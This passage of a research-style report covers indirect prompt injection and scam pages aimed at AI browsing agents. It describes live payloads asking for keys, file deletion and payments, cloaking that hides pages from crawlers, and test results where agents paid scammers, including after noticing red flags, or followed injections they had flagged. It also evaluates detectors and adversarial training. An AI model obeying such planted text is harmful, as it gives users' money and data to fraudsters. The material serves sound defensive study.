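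The definitions differ as well. Khodayari and colleagues count a notice that forbids AI training and tells the AI to ignore its instructions as an injection, whatever its purpose. Google would probably class the same notice as deterrence, separate from its malicious cases. Counting only attempts at theft or destruction, instead of every order to a machine, will reduce the total for the same archive from thousands to a handful.

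Reports on the same sites could also give very different impressions depending on whether they count injections, pages or hosts. Khodayari and colleagues found that 83 percent of the affected pages had one injection each, but 16 hosts had more than 100 each.

### What the searches miss

All three teams relied on Common Crawl, which omits most social media because its crawler skips sites that require a login. This is a serious omission, since Zenity's attack on OpenAI's Atlas began with a comment under a post on X. Google says attackers have used injections on social media and plans a separate study.

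The crawler also skips sites that disallow crawling, so fraudsters can keep a shop out of all three searches with a short entry in its robots.txt file, without hiding anything from customers or agents.

Cloaking would also hide hostile pages from Common Crawl. Of the 139 sites in Andrews' search that recorded whether they had classified the crawler as an AI bot, 136 had done so. A hostile server could recognise the crawler in the same way and send it a harmless page. IlSoftware.it reports that Signals Corps built a test server that sent everyone the same HTML but sent malicious headers only to agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data wouldn't capture pages like this.

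Searches for phrases also miss instructions outside the page's text. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts were meant to add the company's name to the memory of the user's AI assistant. The companies were apparently looking for customers, but a fraudster could use the same kind of button.

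Injections may be far more common in documents that an AI is likely to judge. The same article mentions a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, about 1 percent of which contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. Job applicants can reasonably guess that software will read their résumés, and they have a clear reason to influence it. Most site owners have had neither that expectation nor that incentive, but shop owners will have both if agents come to do much of people's shopping.

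For phishing, the largest gap in these searches is that they can miss pages that persuade an agent without giving it commands. A fake shop may contain no phrase for a search to match. In the tests on search agents, forged sources worked far better than hidden instructions, so the searches count the weaker method. Injected commands are rare, but that is almost no evidence of how many fake shops could fool an agent.

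### Two scams found in July 2026

Security companies have also found individual scams on live sites. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two, and the first is closest to the kind of phishing the cartridge buyer would encounter.

The scammer built a site that looks like documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code that programmers install. Keywords on the site help it appear in searches for that library and for installation problems. An agent that opens the page while fixing a programming error reads that the error comes from a missing licence, which costs $3. The claim appears in the page's structured data and in off-screen text. The agent can pay by card through Stripe, a legitimate payment company, or send a small amount of cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page produces a fake key.

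Programmers sometimes have to buy a licence, and $3 is an ordinary price for a small tool, so the payment looks like one more step in fixing the error. This is consistent with tests in which agents complied most often when a request seemed to serve the user's goal. A small sum is also less likely to reach a spending limit, and the user is less likely to notice it on a statement.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with 10 repositories (folders of code), each linked to a similar website. According to SC Media, these sites asked for small payments on pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses. This is stronger evidence of an organised scheme than anything found in the three searches.

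Zscaler tested the scam on 26 models, using an agent it had built that could browse and make payments. No real money was involved. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set-up favoured the scam, because the agent had no spending limit and was told to decide for itself which tools to use. Zscaler doesn't report how often it repeated each test, so a model that didn't pay in one run might pay in another.

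The test also doesn't show whether the hidden text caused the payment. The visible page asks human visitors for the same payment, and an agent might have paid after reading only the visible text. Zscaler would have had to test a copy of the page without the hidden text to find out.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used the real name with the ending .auction instead of .com. Its structured data listed the genuine domain as the publisher, and hidden text contained instructions for AI systems to treat the site as the official one, rank it first and avoid the word "Auction".

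Zscaler asked the 26 models which addresses they would trust for DeBank, and the answer depended on what else they had seen:

- When the official site was among the pages, no model accepted the fake one.
- When the fake site appeared with other web sources but without the official address, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- When the fake site was the only source, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

This supports giving agents a genuine address to compare with. The hidden text also had little effect on its own, since 24 of the 26 models rejected the site in every version of the test. However, Zscaler asked the models directly whether they trusted the addresses, and a model that spots a fake when asked may miss it during a task.

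### Ten texts on live sites

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live websites for phrases such as "If you are an LLM".

| What the text asked for | Where it was |
|---|---|
| Reveal a secret key | HTML comment |
| Refuse to answer questions about the page | Element switched off by styling |
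| Open the site's administration page | HTML comment |
| Send users to the site | Tiny, nearly transparent text |
| Credit the author and suggest hiring him | Switched-off paragraph in the footer |
| Delete files | Visible text |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | HTML comment |
| Change the AI's output, possibly as a test | Text hidden with a style meant for screen readers |
| Refuse to respond | HTML comment |
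| Donate through a Stripe link | Page metadata |

Sewani presents all ten texts as proof that attackers are actively using the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* is more cautious and calls several of them fairly innocuous. The details support the magazine's view. The text that blocks questions about the page also asks for a poem about corn, and the one that advertises the author's services asks for the word "cows" repeatedly. Sewani considers the ninth text the most technically sophisticated because it imitates an internal Anthropic control code, but whoever wrote it labelled it "AI funnies".

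Even the attempt to get a secret key may not be theft. It includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking contests for the hidden code players have to find. The page could be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people from solving it with a chatbot. Sewani doesn't discuss this possibility.

The two texts about money are harder to dismiss as harmless. The PayPal text gives the amount, the link and every step, which Sewani takes as a sign that it was ready for use. But an agent or its user is much more likely to stop at a demand for $5,000 than at one for $3. Unit 42 had reported a $5,000 PayPal instruction a month earlier, possibly from the same page, so adding up the two companies' findings might count that page twice.

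Sewani noticed that several sites used the same text and suspects organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found the same kind of reuse, and in both cases the innocent explanation is that people copy each other. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint, which published in the same week, found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The linked sites that Zscaler found came to light about two months later.

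### Whether anyone has lost money

None of these reports identifies a confirmed victim. Forcepoint describes the instructions in the ten texts but doesn't report that any AI system followed them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a real advertising reviewer.

OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) says that Zscaler's two campaigns resulted in "financial losses". It is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its text is labelled as AI-generated. Zscaler reports no such losses, and the only agent payments it describes are those in its own test.

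Zscaler checked the scammer's cryptocurrency wallet, whose transactions are public. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the fake licence cost, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier scams. The check is inconclusive because the site also took cards through Stripe, and outsiders can't see those payments.

People have lost money after an AI system gave them false information, for example by calling fraudulent support lines listed in Google's AI summaries. Those people made the calls and payments themselves. A loss caused by an agent would be easier to miss, because the user of a deceived coding agent would see a $3 charge and a report that the agent had bought a licence, and might have no reason to complain.

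## Detecting pages aimed at AI agents

A user who doesn't notice a $3 charge won't report the page that caused it, so software has to find most such pages. A detector can miss hostile pages, and because they are so rare, its false alarms about legitimate pages can easily outnumber its correct detections.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

In the largest search so far, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion archived pages. A detector that caught 90 percent of such pages and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would find about 8,700 of them and raise about 12 million false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,400 would be correct.

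The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of pages that are hostile, r is the share of hostile pages the detector catches, and f is the share of honest pages it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, improving r hardly matters. A detector that caught every hostile page but still flagged 1 percent of honest ones would be right about once in 1,240 alerts. Lowering f helps much more. If f were one in 100,000, the detector would raise about 12,000 false alarms, and 42 percent of its alerts would be correct. For 90 percent of alerts to be correct, f could be only about one in 1.2 million.

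The table shows the share of correct alerts for a detector that catches 90 percent of hostile pages.

| Hostile pages | Correct alerts if it flags 1 honest page in 100 (%) | Correct alerts if it flags 1 in 100,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 (the archive) | 0.07 | 42 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 48 | 99.9 |

An agent's chance of encountering a hostile page may be very different from the rate in the archive, because the agent follows search results and links and may read email and social media that the archive leaves out. But an agent that visits only one bank and a few known suppliers may never encounter a hostile page. Pages that try to steal something are also far rarer than one in 124,000.

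From September 2025 to September 2026, Chen and colleagues collected pages read by a browser agent in public use. A classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them. The researchers added a sample of pages that matched any of 25 text patterns, then had three models vote twice each on whether a page contained a working injection. At least four of the six votes went to 58,036 pages, or 5.3 percent of the distinct candidates. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alerts was correct. The researchers don't say how many pages the agent read in total, so the share that were hostile can't be calculated.

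How often a false alarm interrupts a task matters to the user. If an agent reads 50 legitimate pages during a task and its detector wrongly flags 1 percent of such pages, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent.

### Matching phrases, then checking the matches

Phrase matching takes the least computation of any detection method. Khodayari and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for all 3,963 phrases in a single pass through the text. They rejected machine-learning detectors because running them on more than a billion pages would take too much computation.

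Their phrases matched text on 20,350 archived pages, and 48 percent of them contained real injections. The other 10,674 were false alarms, typically tutorials, code examples or news articles about prompt injection. That is about one false alarm per 112,000 pages searched, a lower rate than any classifier discussed below achieves.

People then had to separate the real injections from the other matches. The researchers kept 1,000 characters of text around each match and grouped matches with the same wording and position. They inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify common kinds of harmless matches, then opened representative pages in a browser. Two reviewers did this without help from a model, whereas Google had its Gemini model sort the matches first. The reviewers accepted every match in a response header as genuine because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Headers supplied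 at least 5,408 of the 12,075 injections in the archive, so much of the total depends on that assumption.

The number of pages a phrase search misses is much harder to establish. Chen and colleagues' collection gives a hint, because a classifier picked out many of its pages without using fixed phrases. Only 11 percent of the injections in it were mainly of the "ignore previous instructions" type, while 25 percent were attempts to give the agent a new role. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 99 percent were attempts to replace the model's task. The two teams sorted their injections differently, but the gap suggests that phrase searches mostly find injections with well-known wording and miss other kinds.

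### Comparing the source with what people see

A page with hidden instructions gives software something that it doesn't show people. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, define this difference as the semantic gap of a page w:

Δ(w) = ext(w) \ vis(w)

The gap is everything a machine can extract from the page, ext(w), minus everything a person can see, vis(w). In one example, a cookie banner looks normal to a person, but a model that reads the image file's transparency data finds a hidden message falsely claiming that all cookies are strictly necessary.

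A detector that looks for gaps between the text in a page's code and the text people see doesn't depend on particular phrases, so it can catch new wording in any language. It would have caught the glasses advertisement that hid its message 24 times. It has to render each page and wait for the scripts to finish, which takes far more time and computing power than searching text. Legitimate pages also hide text, such as descriptions for screen readers, so the detector has to judge what the hidden text is for. If it extracts only text, it should compare in both directions, because a doctored font can show people words that aren't in the code.

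The method fails when the deception is visible. The fake licence page that Zscaler found showed human visitors the same request for $3, so removing its hidden text would have left the scam in place. Shi and colleagues also describe changes to an image that are too slight for people to notice but still affect a model. Searching for hidden text will not find these changes because they are in the visible image itself.

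Shi and colleagues built DPAgent, a tool that explores websites and looks for designs that push people into giving up personal data, such as manipulative consent forms. Its F1 score was 0.82, but that is little evidence of how well it would detect phishing, because fake shops are a different problem from manipulative consent forms.

### Fetching a page under several identities

A cloaked page may have no semantic gap, because each visitor receives an internally consistent page. A checker can detect cloaking by requesting the same address several times, posing in turn as an ordinary browser, a search crawler and an AI agent, and comparing the replies. This would probably have exposed SPLX's demonstration, where the server chose which page to send based only on the user-agent string.

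A more careful server would look for other traces that agents leave, which a disguise may not remove. Fayolle (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ran six agents on test sites and found that attempts to disguise an agent often made it easier to identify, although some agents got past all the anti-bot tools in the test.

A checker that changes only its name could receive the harmless page every time and report that the site is clean. It would be safer to save what the user's own agent received and compare it with what a person's browser gets from a home connection, but this is slow and hard to do for every page.

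Differences between the replies don't prove deception either. Time, for example, serves stripped-down copies to agents. A checker would therefore need to compare the claims that matter, such as the seller, the price and the payment details.

Phishing sites also evade scanners. *TraceScope* (2026) cites earlier research in which standard crawlers couldn't reach up to 61.1 percent of phishing addresses taken from public feeds. Some of those sites had presumably gone offline, while others may have blocked automated browsers. TraceScope uses a language model to operate a browser made to look like one running on an ordinary Mac. The model clicks through the page as a victim would, since some sites reveal the fraud only after a click.

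### Checking the address

Browsers already check addresses against lists of known dangerous sites. The check is fast, it happens before the page loads, and nothing written on the page can influence it. It is also one of the few methods here that can stop a fake shop with no hidden text or commands, if someone has already reported it.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, and took 4.5 days on average to do so. Many scam sites don't last long enough for such a slow blocklist to be much use.

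They also document a 2026 case in which a fake shop posing as the supermarket chain ALDI held the top advertising slot in Google's results. The advertisement offered a television on wheels, which the real chain doesn't sell. After about a second, its landing page redirected visitors to a different domain ending in .shop. The site there made false claims of scarcity and displayed trust seals that named no issuer. A checker would have had to follow the redirect to see the shop's real address, which the fraudster could replace at little cost.

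A blocklist also works poorly when the site itself is legitimate. In the archive data, 2,124 injections were in job advertisements, marketplace listings and similar material on only 25 hosts. Blocking those hosts would block all their legitimate listings too.

### Classifiers that read the page first

A small model can also read each page and decide whether the agent may see it. In November 2025, Perplexity published BrowseSafe, a set of 14,719 pages, about half of them hostile, together with a detector trained for the task. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, the attacks vary in type, position on the page and how openly they are worded. The harmless pages include material that resembles an attack, such as code snippets.

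Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench*, the description published with the data, reports an F1 score of 0.904 for the detector. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model in the comparison, had an F1 score of 0.863 at best. The detector found 84.1 percent of the hostile pages, and 97.8 percent of its alerts were correct. That last figure holds only where half the pages are hostile. The scores imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.7 percent of harmless pages. At that rate, it would raise some 20 million false alarms in the archive.

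Chen and colleagues published a larger successor, BrowseSafe++, in October 2026. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of them use injections found on live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection. Without such pairs, a detector might learn which kinds of page tend to contain attacks instead of learning to recognise the attacks themselves.

The researchers used most of the pairs to train a small detector called BrowseSafe-Guard, which minimises this quantity for each pair:

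L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the page with the injection, x⁻ is the same page without it, and f is the detector's score. The BCE terms penalize misclassifying either page. The last term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows when x⁺ doesn't outscore x⁻ by at least a margin m.

They tested it and general models given only written instructions for the task on 9,175 other pairs. The table shows results for pages supplied as HTML. The shares caught are calculated from the published scores.

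| Detector | Hostile pages caught (%) | Clean pages wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 22.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.4 |

Most of the general models caught nearly all the hostile pages by flagging far too many pages. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to judge 42 percent of the hostile HTML pages and 18 percent of the clean ones. BrowseSafe-Guard did best, but it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do less well on attacks from elsewhere. Its false positive rate also rose to 7.4 percent when it read pages as Markdown.

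BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. At those prices, classifying the 1.2 billion archived pages would cost about $216,000 with BrowseSafe-Guard and at least $22 million with a frontier model.

Chen and colleagues then put the detector in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let an automated attacker revise each injection up to 64 times.

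| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded on the first attempt (%) | 4.00 | 1.37 |
| Succeeded within 8 attempts (%) | 78.91 | 60.35 |
| Succeeded within 64 attempts (%) | 93.55 | 84.18 |
| Harmless tasks completed (%) | 97.85 | 91.21 |

The detector blocked 94.5 percent of the original injections, but most attackers who kept revising their injections still got through. It also blocked 6.9 percent of clean pages, and so stopped that share of harmless tasks. In 14 cases the attack succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, including cases where the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

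How a defence responds to an alert affects whether the agent can still finish its task. PromptGuard, an existing classifier, discards any material it flags, including information the agent needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with the small open model Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Under one type of attack, PromptGuard cut the attacker's success rate from 46.19 to 0.24 percent, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19 percent of the time, compared with 31.90 percent with no defence.

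An attacker can use a filter like this to block an honest page. A rival shop could post a review containing an obvious injection, and agents with the filter would lose access to the whole product page. Removing only the suspicious passage would keep more of the page, if the filter could identify exactly where the passage ended.

### Detectors that read the attacker's text

Attackers can add text to a page to mislead a language model that judges it. In March 2026, Cloudflare found a script on its platform that contained thousands of lines, in several languages, written to convince AI reviewers that the code was legitimate and safe. To test how well such notices work, Cloudflare (2026) took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, about half of them used for phishing, and inserted between 1 and 1,000 notices at random points. It then asked seven unnamed models whether each script was malicious.

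Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90 to 67 percent but raised another's from 65 to 75 percent. With 1,000 notices, the second model's rate reached 91 percent, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious. Twenty notices had little effect on the three strongest models, but 1,000 made them more likely to treat pages as suspicious.

File size probably explains most of Cloudflare's finding that notices work best when they make up less than 1 percent of a file. Detection averaged 53.3 percent for those files, compared with 67.3 percent for the original scripts. But notices are most likely to make up such a small share in very large files, which the models handled badly even without notices. With no notices added, they detected 94.1 percent of malicious scripts under 100 kilobytes and 17.6 percent of those over 3 megabytes. Within any one size group, adding 20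 notices changed detection by about 7 percentage points at most. An attacker may gain more from hiding a few harmful lines in a large library of harmless code than from adding notices to persuade the reviewer.

One commercial detector that Chen and colleagues tested failed to process nearly 12 percent of the HTML pages, mostly because they exceeded its length limit.

Cloudflare tested only malicious scripts, so a model that called everything malicious would have scored 100 percent. In the study, some of the strongest models returned garbled text or refused to answer when a file contained 1,000 or more notices. A system that approves any file not flagged as malicious would let those files through.

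Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before a model reads the code. The equivalent for web pages would be to delete text that people can't see. This would protect the model from hidden arguments, but it would also remove the best evidence of an attack, so a separate program should record the deleted text.

### The agent's own suspicion

An agent could also work out for itself that a site is fraudulent. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 363 scam websites in 26 languages, which they rebuilt from reported cases, and 53 legitimate ones. Before the final step, every scam site displayed a clear warning sign, such as a deposit to a private person that wouldn't count towards the rent. The researchers had to add or complete the sign on about half the sites.

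Six models acted as agents and carried out ordinary requests on these sites. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the harmful step on 11 percent of the scam sites, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 18 percent, Kimi K3 on 23 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35 percent, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash in between. When the researchers instead asked the same models whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97 percent of the scam sites, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them.

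Much of the gap seems to come from how the agents understood the request. In 45 percent of the failures, the agent mentioned a specific problem with the site before going ahead. One noted that withdrawing a 100-rouble bonus required a 200-rouble payment, then made the payment. Agents often reasoned that by asking for the task, the user had accepted the site's terms. They completed 28 percent of the scams that required a payment, but only 2 percent of those that required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

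Across three models, agents were deceived roughly a quarter of the time. Researchers then added one sentence to the request, noting that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. This cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

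A browser maker could add that sentence to every request, or have a model answer the direct question just before each payment to an unfamiliar shop. In the direct test, the six models wrongly flagged an average of about 4 percent of the legitimate sites as scams. If one unfamiliar shop in 50 were fake, about a third of the alerts would be correct. That rate is tolerable if an alert only leads the browser to ask the user, and it is much better than the rate from scanning every page.

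The results may overstate how well the agents detect scams, because the warning signs were always visible and some of the fake trust seals appeared only on scam sites. The fake stationery shop might display no warning sign. Consulting other websites could help, but when the researchers allowed two of the models to do so, neither did in 100 visits.

An agent that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged and followed the injection on 19.7 percent of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8 percent, GPT-5.5 on 2.0 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6 percent.

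The agent was instructed to finish everything without asking for confirmation, and the judge counted any movement towards the injected request as following it, even a change of tone. When success required achieving the attacker's full goal, the original injections worked against Sonnet 5 in only 2.05 percent of tasks.

Software that monitors an agent for signs of doubt has to read the agent's reasoning as well as the messages it writes while working. In 164 of 220 *ScamWorld* failures where the agent had raised a specific concern, the concern appeared only in its reasoning.

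### Training agents to resist

Companies also train the agent itself to ignore injections. Typically, an automated attacker searches for injections that work, and the developers retrain the agent on them. Google and OpenAI are among the companies that do this, according to researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology (He et al.). In November 2026, the researchers reported that training on a larger collection of successful attacks often gave weaker protection.

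The PIPETTE study compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39 percent. The study then retrained the agent on each collection of attacks, using either reinforcement learning or imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, while imitation teaches it to act as it would have on a clean page. The table shows how many of 40 new tasks the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked after training. The last column gives the results for PIPETTE, the study's own method.

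| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference was large. The other three were only one or two tasks, and the two Llama collections were almost the same size. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the rates are higher than on typical tasks.

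Collection size itself is unlikely to cause the damage, since PIPETTE's collections were the largest and protected best. The researchers attribute it to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick with new wording. Both older tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so rewording the same trick can count as variety.

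PIPETTE uses a language model to describe the strategy behind each successful attack and keeps a list of these strategies. For each success, the attack tool gets an extra reward of 1 − ES, where ES, from 0 to 1, measures how fully the known strategies explain the new attack. A reworded version of an old attack therefore gets almost no extra reward. The researchers haven't checked ES against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition explains the whole gap.

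The full method also teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether what it just read contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves a goal the user set. The protected Qwen3-4B obeyed fewer than 0.5 percent of standard injections. Under the attack in which PromptGuard's agent finished 16.19 percent of its tasks, PIPETTE's agent finished 58.10 percent. Attackers who used only a small model to write the attacks, with about 250 attempts per task, still succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 tasks.

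Resistance rates for commercial agents depend just as much on the number of attempts, as the BrowseSafe-Guard test showed with an unprotected Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Rates published without that number, for Anthropic's Opus 5 or any other model, are hard to compare.

These rates also cover only injected commands. An agent that asked itself both of PIPETTE's questions could still give the card details to the fake stationery shop.
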